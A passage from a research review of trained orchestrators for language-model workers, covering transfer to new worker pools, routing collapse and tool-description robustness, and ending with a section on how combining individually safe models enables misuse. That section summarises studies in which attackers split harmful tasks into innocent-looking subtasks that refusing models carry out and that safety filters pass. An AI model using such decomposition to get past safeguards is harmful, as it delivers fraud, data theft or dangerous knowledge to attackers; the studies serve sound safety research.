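*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* comes closest to repeating Su and colleagues' transfer test. Its orchestrator, ParaManager, has four billion parameters and can make up to four calls at once in each of twelve rounds. It first learned to imitate 4,470 successful trajectories from a larger model, including some that recovered from failed calls. Without that stage, reinforcement learning produced a model that stopped using tools and answered directly. ParaManager then trained with GRPO on 3,742 mathematics problems. Its reward covered correctness, valid formatting and efficiency, with a bonus for making parallel calls and using at least three different tools.

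The training pool had three workers: Qwen3-30B, a coding model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For the test, the researchers replaced all three with larger models and updated the descriptions. The tools and agent roles, such as critic and code writer, stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four mathematics competitions. In a "vote", one model answers each question eight times and the most common answer counts.

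| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single answer | 78.8 | 67.1 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, vote | 86.7 | 80.0 | 96.4 | 76.7 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, vote | 83.3 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 66.7 | 84.2 |
| ToolOrchestra | 83.3 | 78.8 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 81.9 |
| ParaManager | 86.7 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 75.0 | 86.5 |

Majority voting is the right baseline because an orchestrator usually gets several attempts at a question, and several attempts help even without coordination. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, at least two of three independent attempts will be correct 78% of the time. Voting over repeated attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average by ten points. Anyone who compared an orchestrator with a single answer would wrongly attribute that gain to delegation.

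Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. An orchestrator might correct it by giving the question to a different model or asking for a check, so a score above the vote is better evidence of useful coordination. Voting works as a baseline only for questions with short answers that a program can compare, not for tasks like booking a restaurant table.

ParaManager's average was 1.6 points higher than that of the best vote. This small lead came entirely from AIME 2025, where ten points amount to three questions. On the other three competitions, ParaManager did no better than the Gemini vote. GPT-OSS-120B was particularly strong on AIME 2025, and a vote with that model alone scored slightly higher there than ParaManager. ParaManager therefore didn't beat the top-scoring vote on any single competition, but it came out ahead on average because it did fairly well on all four.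 That is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model will suit a given test.

The comparison may also favour ParaManager. It could make up to 48 calls per question, and one of its tools samples several answers in a single call. The paper compares the token use of different orchestrators but doesn't give token figures for the votes. It also doesn't include a vote that pools answers from all three new models, which would show how much of ParaManager's score came simply from having different models available.

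ParaManager had a larger advantage with its training pool. It averaged 82.3 on the same four competitions, against 78.0 for the best vote. It therefore made about 20% fewer errors than the best vote, compared with about 11% fewer with the new pool. Some of its skill may have failed to transfer, or the new workers may have had fewer complementary strengths. As with ToolOrchestra, deciding between these explanations would require a second orchestrator trained on the new pool.

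ToolOrchestra's released weights scored 3.0 points below the best vote but 7.1 points above the best single answer, so the model could make some use of the unfamiliar workers. It faced a harder test than ParaManager did, because it also had to work with ParaManager's tools and agent roles. The main evidence for ToolOrchestra's success with new workers comes from comparisons with single models, and this result shows that a system can beat a single answer and still lose to a vote. Su and colleagues didn't compare ToolOrchestra with a vote by Claude Opus 4.1.

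ParaManager may transfer to new workers simply because it needs little information about each one. After training, it divided its calls almost equally among its three original workers (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%). The paper describes this as using the models' complementary strengths, but the coding model was far weaker at mathematics, scoring 21.7% on AIME 2025 compared with 70.4% for GPT-OSS-20B. An orchestrator that spreads its calls evenly and cross-checks the results would transfer easily to another pool of three good models, whether or not it used their descriptions.

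### Anonymous workers and credit for single decisions

In *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make workers interchangeable by design. Their seven-billion-parameter orchestrator receives labels such as model_a and model_b instead of the models' names, along with separate rankings of the workers by ability and cost.

E³-Orch works through a task in milestones, intermediate goals it can check. One test question concerns a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art and asks which of the bishops who consecrated its subject never became pope. E³-Orch first identified the man in the portrait, then found who had consecrated him, then checked which of them became pope. For each milestone, it wrote a plan that divided the work into steps, assigned a worker to each step and marked which steps depended on others. Independent steps ran at the same time.

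Instead of giving all those decisions the same credit, as standard GRPO does, Liu and colleagues use tree-structured rollouts to estimate the value of each milestone and plan:

1. The orchestrator makes two complete attempts at a task.
2. The training program picks a decision at random, keeps everything that happened before it, and has the orchestrator make that decision again in several different ways. The orchestrator then continues each alternative to the end.
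3. The program repeats this branching, which adds up to 16 more attempts.
4. It scores each decision by the results of all the attempts that grew out of it.

Alternatives at the same branching point share the same history, so an early stroke of luck can't make one look better than another. Luck after the branching point still can, especially when only a few attempts follow a decision. Liu and colleagues therefore avoid using the plain success rate. If n attempts follow a decision and k of them succeed, they represent its unknown chance of success by the distribution

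ψ₁ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

The reward for a decision is the probability that its success rate, ψ₁, is greater than ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, n + 1), the distribution for a decision with no successes in n attempts. One success in one attempt gives a reward of 0.83, and four in four gives 0.996, though a plain success rate would score both as perfect. Two successes in four attempts get 0.92, more than one in one, because there is more evidence for them.

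A second reward compares each decision's later costs with those of its alternatives, and a third checks that the plan is valid. Correctness counts ten times as much as either. When Liu and colleagues replaced the trees with independent attempts, average scores fell by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.2 in simulated household and shopping tasks, and 4.2 in research tasks.

In the configuration that Liu and colleagues published, the two training workers, model_a and model_b, are both Qwen2.5-7B. The "stronger" one differs only in that it can handle twice as much text at once and has twice the assigned cost. During training, E³-Orch learned to use it more for household tasks, which probably involve long histories, and less for mathematics.

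In the first transfer test, GPT-5-mini replaced Qwen2.5-7B behind the same two labels. E³-Orch had the highest score on all seven benchmarks, and its average rose from 45.4 to 70.2. Every other method improved too, since GPT-5-mini is a much better worker. Comparing each method with Reflexion, in which a single model retries after criticising its earlier attempts, removes most of that effect. E³-Orch's lead over Reflexion fell from 16.8 points to 10.0. MasRouter, a trained system that chooses a form of collaboration, a set of roles and a model for each role, went from 11.3 points ahead of Reflexion to 0.4 points behind.

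The labels and rankings didn't change in this test, so E³-Orch received no new information. The result shows that hiding workers' identities can make them easy to replace as long as the rankings stay accurate, but not that the orchestrator can learn about a new worker from its description.

Liu and colleagues ran two further tests that did change the descriptions. In one, they added a third worker, the larger Qwen2.5-14B. In the other, they replaced model_b with a mathematics specialist and gave the orchestrator separate rankings for general and mathematical ability. The table shows average scores over the seven benchmarks. AgentFlow is another trained orchestrator.

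| System | Original pool | Third worker added | Mathematics specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| E³-Orch | 45.4 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| AgentFlow | 42.1 | 42.9 | 41.6 |
| MasRouter | 40.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |

MasRouter lost 7.8 points in the first test and 9.0 in the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the first loss to the larger number of options it had to choose from. That can't be the full explanation, because MasRouter lost more in the second test, which still had only two workers. AgentFlow's scores hardly changed, so a trained orchestrator can perform about as well after these changes without E³-Orch's training method.

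E³-Orch clearly benefited from the third worker. It also used fewer tokens than either of the other systems, so it didn't send everything to the largest model. The test with the specialist is less convincing. If E³-Orch had used the new rankings well, its scores should have risen mainly in mathematics. But they rose by an average of 0.8 points in mathematics and 0.9 on the other benchmarks, where the specialist ranked below the general model. Liu and colleagues report how E³-Orch divided its calls during training but not how it divided them in this test. They acknowledge that all their tests assumed accurate and stable profiles.

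### Rewritten tools and a new function

*AdaReasoner* provides the best evidence that varied training makes a model read tool descriptions. Its seven-billion-parameter model answers questions about images using tools that can, for example, locate an object, read text or draw a path. The model was first trained to imitate prepared trajectories, then trained with a version of GRPO that also rewarded well-formed tool calls.

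The researchers trained one version of the model with ordinary tool definitions. For another, they replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings such as Func_X7a2 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the descriptions. This version could learn what a tool did only from its description. They then tested both versions on tools with the same functions but completely different definitions.

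On VSP, a benchmark of route planning in images, the version with ordinary training scored 28.0, no better than the original model's 28.1, while the version with randomised definitions scored 78.9. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On jigsaw puzzles, the two versions scored 59.2 and 83.5 respectively. They scored almost the same on GUIChat, a set of questions about screenshots.

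The paper also presents VSP as an unseen task, but it was unseen only in the imitation stage, which used only jigsaw puzzles. The reinforcement learning stage included VSP, so it is mainly a test of new tool definitions. Two earlier visual systems scored much lower with new definitions on V*, a test of finding details in images. DeepEyes fell from 90.1 to 67.5, and PixelReasoner fell from 84.3 to 53.4.

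This result supports Su and colleagues' general idea that variety in training helps a model adapt, but it doesn't show whether ToolOrchestra's kind of variety has the same effect. ToolOrchestra changes which tools are available and what they cost, while AdaReasoner changes how the tools' definitions describe them. A renamed tool also behaves exactly as it did before, whereas a new worker model may have different strengths, and its description may not capture them well.

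In a separate experiment, *AdaReasoner* left a route planner out of training and first offered it during the test. The planner uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path around obstacles, which none of the training tools could do. The model called it about once for every two problems, and 94.5% of the calls worked. Its score for finding routes rose from 44.8 to 62.3. This contradicts *WeaveAgent*'s conclusion that a model must be trained with a tool before it will use it.

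But the model also called the planner when it only had to check a route, where the planner didn't help, and its score on those problems fell from 94.2 to 80.0. The effect was worse for a version that had learned to check its own work and backtrack. Its overall score fell from 91.4 without the planner to 68.6 with it, and only 16.9% of its planner calls worked.

When the researchers included the planner in reinforcement learning, the model learned to use it for finding routes and almost never for checking them. It then scored 96.3 and 99.2 on the two kinds of problem. The original model had learned how to call the planner from its description alone, but it needed practice to learn when the planner was useful. The paper calls adaptation without that practice unstable.

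The models in this experiment seem to have trained with ordinary definitions, so it is unclear whether randomised definitions would have prevented the misuse. An obvious next test would be to train a model with randomised definitions, then offer it both the planner and a useless tool with an equally attractive description.

### The tests by kind of novelty

The table includes ToolOrchestra's two tests for comparison. Most of the evidence concerns new workers in familiar roles, and the evidence on new functions comes from a single tool.

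| What was new | System | Change between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | TRINITY, Xu and colleagues | Four new benchmarks, same seven workers | Higher average than any single worker |
| Tasks only | Conductor, Nielsen and colleagues | Three new benchmarks, same seven workers | 0.4 to 2.7 points above the best worker |
| Names and descriptions | *AdaReasoner* | All definitions rewritten, same functions | 78.9 on VSP, against 28.0 with ordinary training |
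| Subset of a known pool | Conductor, Nielsen and colleagues | Only proprietary or only open workers | No loss with proprietary workers; beat Claude Sonnet 4 with open ones |
| Workers in familiar roles | ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues | Nearly all workers replaced | Slightly above the best worker on two benchmarks, ten points above on a third |
| Workers in familiar roles | ParaManager, *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | All three workers replaced | 86.5 in mathematics, against 84.9 for the best vote |
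| Workers in familiar roles | E³-Orch, Liu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini behind the same labels | Best of all methods on seven benchmarks |
| A worker and the format of its profile | E³-Orch, Liu and colleagues | Mathematics specialist and separate rankings | Rose from 45.4 to 46.3; MasRouter fell from 40.0 to 31.0 |
| Larger pool | E³-Orch, Liu and colleagues | Third worker added | Rose from 45.4 to 47.7; MasRouter fell from 40.0 to 32.1 |
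| Prices | ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues | Prices from another hosting company | Same accuracy, about 18% cheaper |
| Function | *AdaReasoner* | Route planner added | Finding routes rose from 44.8 to 62.3; checking them fell from 94.2 to 80.0 |

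## The case against transfer: policies that fit the pool they were trained on

A sceptic can accept nearly every score from the transfer tests and still doubt that orchestrators transfer. Training rewards whatever produces correct final answers, and in a fixed pool the easiest way to produce them is to learn which worker usually does best and keep calling it. An orchestrator that does this will do well on a benchmark because that worker does well, and its score will look the same as that of an orchestrator that matches each step to the right worker. The difference appears only when the best worker is replaced by workers the orchestrator has never used.

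If this is right, trained orchestrators should send most of their calls to very few workers, and they should do worse when something that was constant in training changes, even the phrasing of a request. Researchers have found both effects, although much of their evidence comes from systems simpler than a modern orchestrator.

### How outcome reward produces routing collapse

*SkillOrchestra* (2026), a paper from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Salesforce, counts reliance on one option as routing collapse only if other options offer a better balance of accuracy and cost. The condition matters because always choosing the same option is sensible if it is always the best one.

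Suppose a pool contains a large model that answers 80% of questions correctly and a small specialist that answers 60% correctly but is better at chemistry. Early in training, the orchestrator chooses between them about equally and hasn't learned to treat chemistry questions differently. Choosing the large model earns more reward on average, so training makes the orchestrator more likely to choose it for every question, including those about chemistry.

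The orchestrator could correct this later only if it kept trying the specialist. When GRPO trains on groups of eight attempts at each question, an orchestrator that chooses evenly between the two workers will try both in more than 99% of groups. Once it chooses the large model 98% of the time, 85% of groups contain no call to the specialist, so they provide no evidence that the specialist would have done better. PPO has a similar weakness because it also learns only from the calls the policy makes.

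Shared credit adds to the problem because, when the final answer is correct, training also reinforces unnecessary calls to the strongest worker. Few training methods check for this. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey explicitly estimates how changing a single message would have affected the outcome.

Calls can become concentrated on a few workers even when all the workers are about the same size. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, trained an orchestrator with ten workers of about eight billion parameters each. In the first round of training on programming problems, no worker had more than a 20% chance of going first. By the fifth round, two workers had a combined chance of 66%. One of the two had been at only 7% a round earlier, so the eventual favourite may depend partly on chance and on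 when training stops. The training also penalised using many workers, so the reward for correct answers wasn't the only cause.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how sensitive the orchestrator's choices were to each worker's output. Some of the workers it called most often had little influence on its choices, while some it rarely called had a lot. Counting calls is therefore a poor way to find out which workers a policy depends on.

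### Collapse in Router-R1 and ToolOrchestra

*SkillOrchestra* reports that Router-R1 sent 98.02% of its calls on nine benchmarks to LLaMA-3.1-70B, the most expensive of its six workers. No other worker received more than 0.92%.

Router-R1 still averaged 41.6 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 33.8 for a baseline that sent every question to the largest model. Almost all its calls went to one worker, so that advantage can't have come from choosing well among workers. It probably came from dividing questions into parts and combining the answers. A collapsed policy can therefore still score well on benchmarks.

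Router-R1 may behave this way simply because cost had no weight in its main experiments. ToolOrchestra's training did include a cost term, as well as changing pools, but on the FRAMES benchmark it still sent 99.7% of its search calls to GPT-5-mini and 97.9% of its answer calls to GPT-5.

Su and colleagues' figures looked far more balanced, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each receiving a third of the calls. Both sets of figures can be correct, because an orchestrator that always uses the same worker for each role will still look balanced in totals across roles. But such an orchestrator may have learned only that GPT-5-mini searches and GPT-5 answers, which would be useless in a pool without either model.

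Concentration alone doesn't prove collapse. SkillOrchestra's own system sent every search call to Qwen3-32B, which the paper presents as efficient because the model was cheap and good enough. Whether ToolOrchestra's pattern counts as collapse depends on whether better choices were available.

### A written handbook of skills

SkillOrchestra leaves the orchestrator's weights unchanged and puts what it learns about workers into a written handbook:

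1. The system tries different workers on the same questions and records which attempts succeed.
2. A language model compares a successful attempt with a failed one and describes the missing skill, such as symbolic logic.
3. The system counts each worker's successes and failures on each skill. It then splits skills that seem too broad and merges those on which the workers perform alike.
4. It tests different versions of the handbook and selects one that suits the orchestrator, because a weak orchestrator may confuse very specific skills.

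When a new step arises, the orchestrator identifies the skills it needs and gives each a weight w. The system then chooses the worker with the highest value of

Σ w · α / (α + β) − λ · C,

where α and β reflect the worker's successes and failures on a skill, C is its cost and λ is the importance of cost. Suppose a step needs only one skill, an expensive worker has a success rate of 0.8 and a cost of 0.5, and a cheap one has a success rate of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. If λ is 0.6, the expensive worker scores 0.50 and the cheap one 0.54, so the system chooses the cheap one.

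SkillOrchestra averaged 47.4 on the seven question-answering benchmarks, 5.8 points more than Router-R1, and cost 38.4 cents to run, compared with 51.8 cents for Router-R1. On FRAMES, it scored 84.3% for $72.70, while ToolOrchestra scored 76.3% for $92.70. The paper reports that SkillOrchestra's learning cost was 1/700 of Router-R1's and 1/300 of ToolOrchestra's.

These results suggest that better choices were available to both trained orchestrators, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. By default, SkillOrchestra uses up to 50 questions from each benchmark to build its handbook and up to 50 more to select a version. ToolOrchestra trained on other tasks, so part of SkillOrchestra's lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks.

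A new orchestrator can also use the handbook. The researchers wrote a handbook with Qwen2.5-3B as the orchestrator, then gave it unchanged to four other models. The table shows average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks.

| Orchestrator | Without handbook | With handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (original) | 40.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 58.0 |
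| Mistral-7B | 36.5 | 59.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 46.5 | 61.3 |

This is a different kind of transfer from the one in dispute, since the orchestrator changed and the workers stayed the same. *SkillOrchestra* says the handbook also works with updated pools, but its experiments don't include a new worker. Adding one should be fairly easy, because the list of skills would still apply and only the new worker's record would be missing.

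However, that record could be unreliable. In an example handbook for mathematics, each worker's record comes from 20 problems spread over at least a dozen skills, so a 100% success rate on a skill may reflect a single problem. LLaMA-3.1-70B solved three of the 20 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Failures after a change in wording

A policy can also fit the way people phrased its training tasks. In *Learning Compositional Meta-Routing for Agentic Workflows*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) built a router that reads a task and decides which of five operations it needs: breaking the task into parts, retrieving information, running code, delegating to a specialist or verifying a result. They compared it with a static policy that used one sequence of operations for each of three broad types of work.

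On 108 standard tasks, the learned router succeeded every time, as did an ideal router that knew which operations each task needed. The static policy succeeded on 93.5% and cost more. On another 108 tasks with different phrasing, the learned router's success rate fell to 75.9%, while the static policy's stayed at 93.5%. In some of the failures, two records disagreed and the router failed to detect that it needed to check which was newer, so it returned outdated information.

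This is weak evidence about language models, which are much better at recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing. Vidra and colleagues' router consisted of five small statistical classifiers that took words and word fragments as input, and its training data used only one template for each kind of task. But the experiment does show that a standard test can miss this weakness. With a stricter threshold for adding an operation, the router chose exactly the ideal operations on the standard tasks, but its success rate on the reworded tasks was only 69.4%.

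Similar failures affect the retrievers that select tools when a pool is too large to list in the prompt. In StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, the descriptions of the full catalogue take up about 172,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 407 for a retriever's top five tools. If the retriever leaves out the right tool, the orchestrator can't call it, however well it reads descriptions.

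*When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a retriever on 1,100 requests written in the style of one dataset, ToolBench, and tested it on 4,996 requests from a mixture of sources, using the same catalogue of tools. The table shows how often the retriever's first 20 suggestions included at least one correct tool.

| Retriever | ToolBench-style requests | Mixed requests |
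|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 80.8% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned on ToolBench style | 91.8% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture | 87.3% | 85.2% |

Fine-tuning on one style raised scores by 11 points on similar requests but lowered them by 51 points on the mixture. For five of the sources in the mixture, the retriever found a correct tool for 0% to 8.3% of requests.

Rewording the requests alone did not reproduce the collapse. Performance dropped sharply only when both the requests and the way they were paired with tools changed. Fine-tuning on the mixture avoided the collapse and lowered scores on ToolBench-style requests by only 4.5 points. Adding twenty examples from each of the five failing sources also recovered most of the loss, although five examples were usually too few.

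### Trying a tool before relying on it

An orchestrator can learn about a tool by trying it as well as by reading its description. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this with a method called ToolMaster. A model first imitates examples in which a stronger model tests tools and corrects its mistakes, then practises with GRPO.

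In one test question, a model has to compare the lengths of two people's first names. The ToolMaster model begins by checking that a tool for extracting first names works on the names in the question. A model trained with another method, ToolRL, invents a parameter that the tools don't have, gets a series of errors and gives up.

Gao and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tools partly support the sceptics. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of tasks with TMDB, a film database that was absent from training. Training with ToolMaster raised this to 86%, but four other training methods lowered it to between 56% and 68%. On ToolHop, another benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the same four methods raised the model's score from 17% to between 27% and 34%, and ToolMaster raised it to 37%. Training on one collection of tools can therefore help or harm performance on another. ToolMaster's gain on TMDB was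 smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 79% to 82%.

The researchers then sorted ToolHop's tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. They compared ToolMaster with a model trained without the trials. ToolMaster's calls succeeded more often in every group, and its gains in correct answers were larger on questions that required an unfamiliar tool. On 330 questions that needed tools from all three groups, the other model used the group most like its training tools more than the others, while ToolMaster used the three about equally. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary training can bias a model towards familiar tools, and that practice in trying new ones reduces the bias.

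Trials would probably be less useful for judging a worker, because one answer is much weaker evidence of its reliability than one function call often is of whether the model has used the right parameters. Testing workers in advance on questions with known answers, as SkillOrchestra does, seems more suitable. Trials can also have real consequences, as testing a booking tool may make a real booking. Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or an isolated environment for tools with side effects.

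### Replacing models in production

A survey of people working at companies also suggests that systems come to depend on particular models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which the technology publication VentureBeat questioned people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system during the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Within that group, 70% said the change had taken at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it had taken almost no effort. For 45% of the group, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

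The survey covered AI systems in general, and many of them may not have used an orchestrator. It had no question about which parts of the application needed work. Engineers may have had to rewrite prompts or tests, which wouldn't show whether a trained policy can adapt to new workers. The replaced model could also have been the orchestrator. PayPal gave that kind of problem as a reason to do less fine-tuning, because it would have to repeat the work for every new model.

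Other data suggest that many teams switch models quickly despite the difficulty. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports figures from the cloud company Vercel that give AI models a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. If pools change that often, a company that had to retrain its orchestrator after each change would be retraining almost continually.

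### The reply from those who expect transfer

Researchers who expect transfer can accept that collapse happens but argue that better training prevents it. Random pools keep the orchestrator trying workers other than the one it calls most, and a cost term discourages needless calls to expensive ones. ToolOrchestra used both methods, and its lead over its untrained base model grew when Su and colleagues replaced the workers. AdaReasoner's randomised tool definitions and the retriever fine-tuned on mixed requests also show that variety in training can prevent severe failures.

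This is good evidence against complete collapse but weaker evidence against memorisation, because an orchestrator that had only learned a ranking of its training workers would also vary its calls as the pool changed. The favourable results also come from training that varied the same thing as the test, such as tool definitions or styles of request. MasRouter, by contrast, lost 7.8 points when researchers added one worker. The sceptics are probably right about policies trained with a single fixed pool, but there is still too little evidence to judge policies trained with varied pools.

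### A test that would separate the two views

A decisive test would need two pools of equal strength with no workers in common. The pools should match on the score of their best worker, the score from majority voting, and the share of questions that at least one worker can answer, which is the highest score an orchestrator could get by always choosing the right worker. Within each pool, the workers should have clearly different strengths, because otherwise an orchestrator could choose at random and do just as well.

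Researchers would then train three copies of the same base model on the same tasks. The first would always have the whole of pool A, the second would have changing selections from pool A with changing prices, and the third would have pool B. All three would take the test with pool B, along with the untrained base model. The third copy provides the ceiling. For each of the other two, the degree of transfer would be

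T = (S − S₀) / (S_B − S₀),

where S is the orchestrator's score with pool B, S₀ is the untrained model's score and S_B is the score of the copy trained on pool B. If the untrained model scored 60, the transferred policy 66 and the retrained policy 70, T would be 0.6.

Some of that 0.6 would come from general skills that don't depend on the pool. Researchers could estimate how much by repeating the test with blank descriptions. If T stayed at 0.6, the orchestrator would not be using the descriptions. The main test would use accurate descriptions, although in practice someone might write them to mislead the orchestrator. The main test should also include reworded tasks, in case the policy has learned to rely on particular phrases.

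A separate part of the test would add a tool with a new function that is necessary for some tasks and useless for others. Researchers should report results for the two sets of tasks separately, because a combined score could hide a mixed result like the one AdaReasoner had with its route planner.

Each copy would need several training runs with different random seeds, because which worker a policy calls most often may depend on chance. The test would also need many questions, since a single comparison on a benchmark the size of FRAMES could easily miss a real three-point difference.

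If T were close to 1 for the copy trained with changing selections and close to 0 for the one trained with a fixed pool, the sceptics would be right about fixed pools and ToolOrchestra's remedy would work. Low values for both would support the sceptics' broader claim, while high values for both would mean that orchestrators transfer well even without varied training. Five runs of each copy, fifteen in total, seem feasible given the modest scale of ToolOrchestra's training.

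## Whether combining safe models gives an unsafe system

An orchestrator that works well with unfamiliar workers can also pass them parts of a harmful task. Each worker may have passed its developer's safety tests, but developers usually test one model at a time. A model can pass because it refuses harmful requests or because it is too weak to carry them out. The argument that a system built from such models can still be unsafe rests on four claims:

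1. A person or an orchestrator can split many harmful tasks into parts that look harmless, or that are harmful but easy.
2. A worker responds to the request it receives, so it will often carry out parts of a task that it would refuse as a whole.
3. Nothing else in the system stops the task, including the orchestrator, which has all of it.
4. The finished parts add up to a harm that no single model in the system would or could have caused.

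Experiments support the first two claims well. The third depends on who controls the orchestrator and how it divides the work. Testing the fourth requires comparing the system with each model acting alone, and some results look much less alarming after that comparison.

### A strong model and a willing one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested the argument experimentally in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. At each turn, their adversary uses everything the models have returned so far to choose a model from a set and write a prompt for it. It succeeds if any output meets a fixed criterion for harm. The adversary runs the same loop as an orchestrator but with a malicious goal, although in these tests it followed a set plan instead of a learned policy.

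In the main test, the adversary wanted working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. It gave the difficult, harmless part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy, openly harmful part to a weaker model that usually complies. The table shows the success rate across 300 cases, as judged by GPT-4.

| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
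|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone, whether or not the adversary split the task. Splitting the task between two calls to Llama 2 70B also achieved very little, so the jump to 43% must have come from combining the two models. But that was the largest gain in the experiment. Mistral 7B could already do about a quarter of the tasks alone, so it was hardly safe to begin with, and Mixtral's gain of six points is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

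The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow as both kinds of model improved, since stronger pairs usually did better in their tests. But stronger open models could also reduce the advantage of combining models, because a frontier model that refuses has less to add if the open model can do the whole task alone.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, repeated the design with newer models. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safety-trained models refused to answer and weak models usually got wrong. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the original questions correctly when asked directly. The small model answered 45.3% correctly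 with GPT-5's help, and 50.6% after it was trained to break the questions down.

That comparison exaggerates the gain, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Guessing would get 25% right if each question had four options, so GPT-5's help was probably worth 20 to 25 points. GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so its safety training still blocked or spoiled a good part of the attack. Splitting questions added less with models that seldom refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 64.7% right when asked directly and 79.3% with splitting.

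### Splitting a task without a second model

An attacker may not need a second model to do the harmful part. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and financial fraud, for agents working in a simulated company. They used GPT-4o to divide each task into about six subtasks. They then gave the agent under test either the whole task or one subtask at a time, clearing its memory between subtasks.

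Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 (both released in 2026), refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed attempted every whole task but completed none. The harm therefore required a capable agent, and the capable agents rarely did it unless splitting the task hid its purpose.

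GPT-4o had instructions to disguise that purpose, and did so well enough that three separate safety filters, which checked each subtask alone, passed about 97% of them. An orchestrator serving ordinary customers would have no reason to write such subtasks, so the study measures what a determined attacker could achieve. Kothamasu and colleagues note that the attackers behind an espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, also divided their operation into subtasks for Claude Code.

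An ordinary orchestrator can accidentally hide a danger from its workers. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks with innocent instructions. The danger was elsewhere, such as in a fake login page or in a document containing passwords that the agent was supposed to send to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when it worked for a GPT-5 orchestrator. The figure was about 91% when Sonnet was both orchestrator and worker, so GPT-5's judgement can't be the main explanation for the increase.

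Both figures are high partly because one harmful run out of three was enough to count. The composed system also had more opportunity to finish something harmful because it could take up to 25 steps, compared with 15 for Sonnet alone.

A smaller test removed some of these differences. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when alone but had never refused as a worker. They gave Sonnet either the original instruction or all the orchestrator's subtasks joined together. Sonnet caused harm on 27.9% of tasks with the original instruction and 79.1% with the subtasks. The researchers had chosen tasks where the effect had already appeared, so the true gap is probably smaller. But because Sonnet saw every subtask at once, its failure to refuse must have come partly from how the orchestrator reworded the task, not only from seeing one piece at a time.

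### Combinations of agent skills

Researchers have tested a similar argument on agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability, such as reading a calendar or sending messages. People download skills from public collections, and security scanners usually check each one separately. An agent can combine the abilities that skills provide much as an orchestrator combines tools, although skills aren't workers.

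In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that could together produce one of eight kinds of cyberattack. In one pair, the first skill loads settings that include passwords, and the second sends data to an outside service. Each skill is useful and harmless alone, but together they can leak the passwords.

The researchers tested 560 pairs of skills with a prompt that hinted at how the two fitted together. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused the intended harm in 27.9% of trials, and one running on GPT-4o-mini did so in 9.7%. A separate comparison of five models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8, also showed differences that held across all eight kinds of attack. Zhou and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to how well each model connects the two skills, and less to its safety training. If so, giving the skills to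 a more capable model could be more dangerous.

The selected pairs of skills caused harm in 17.0% of trials, and random pairs in 3.1%, even when the prompt described only an innocent task. After the researchers rewrote both skills in each pair to work together better, the rate for selected pairs rose to 52.3%, while three commercial scanners still passed 92% to 97% of the individual skills.

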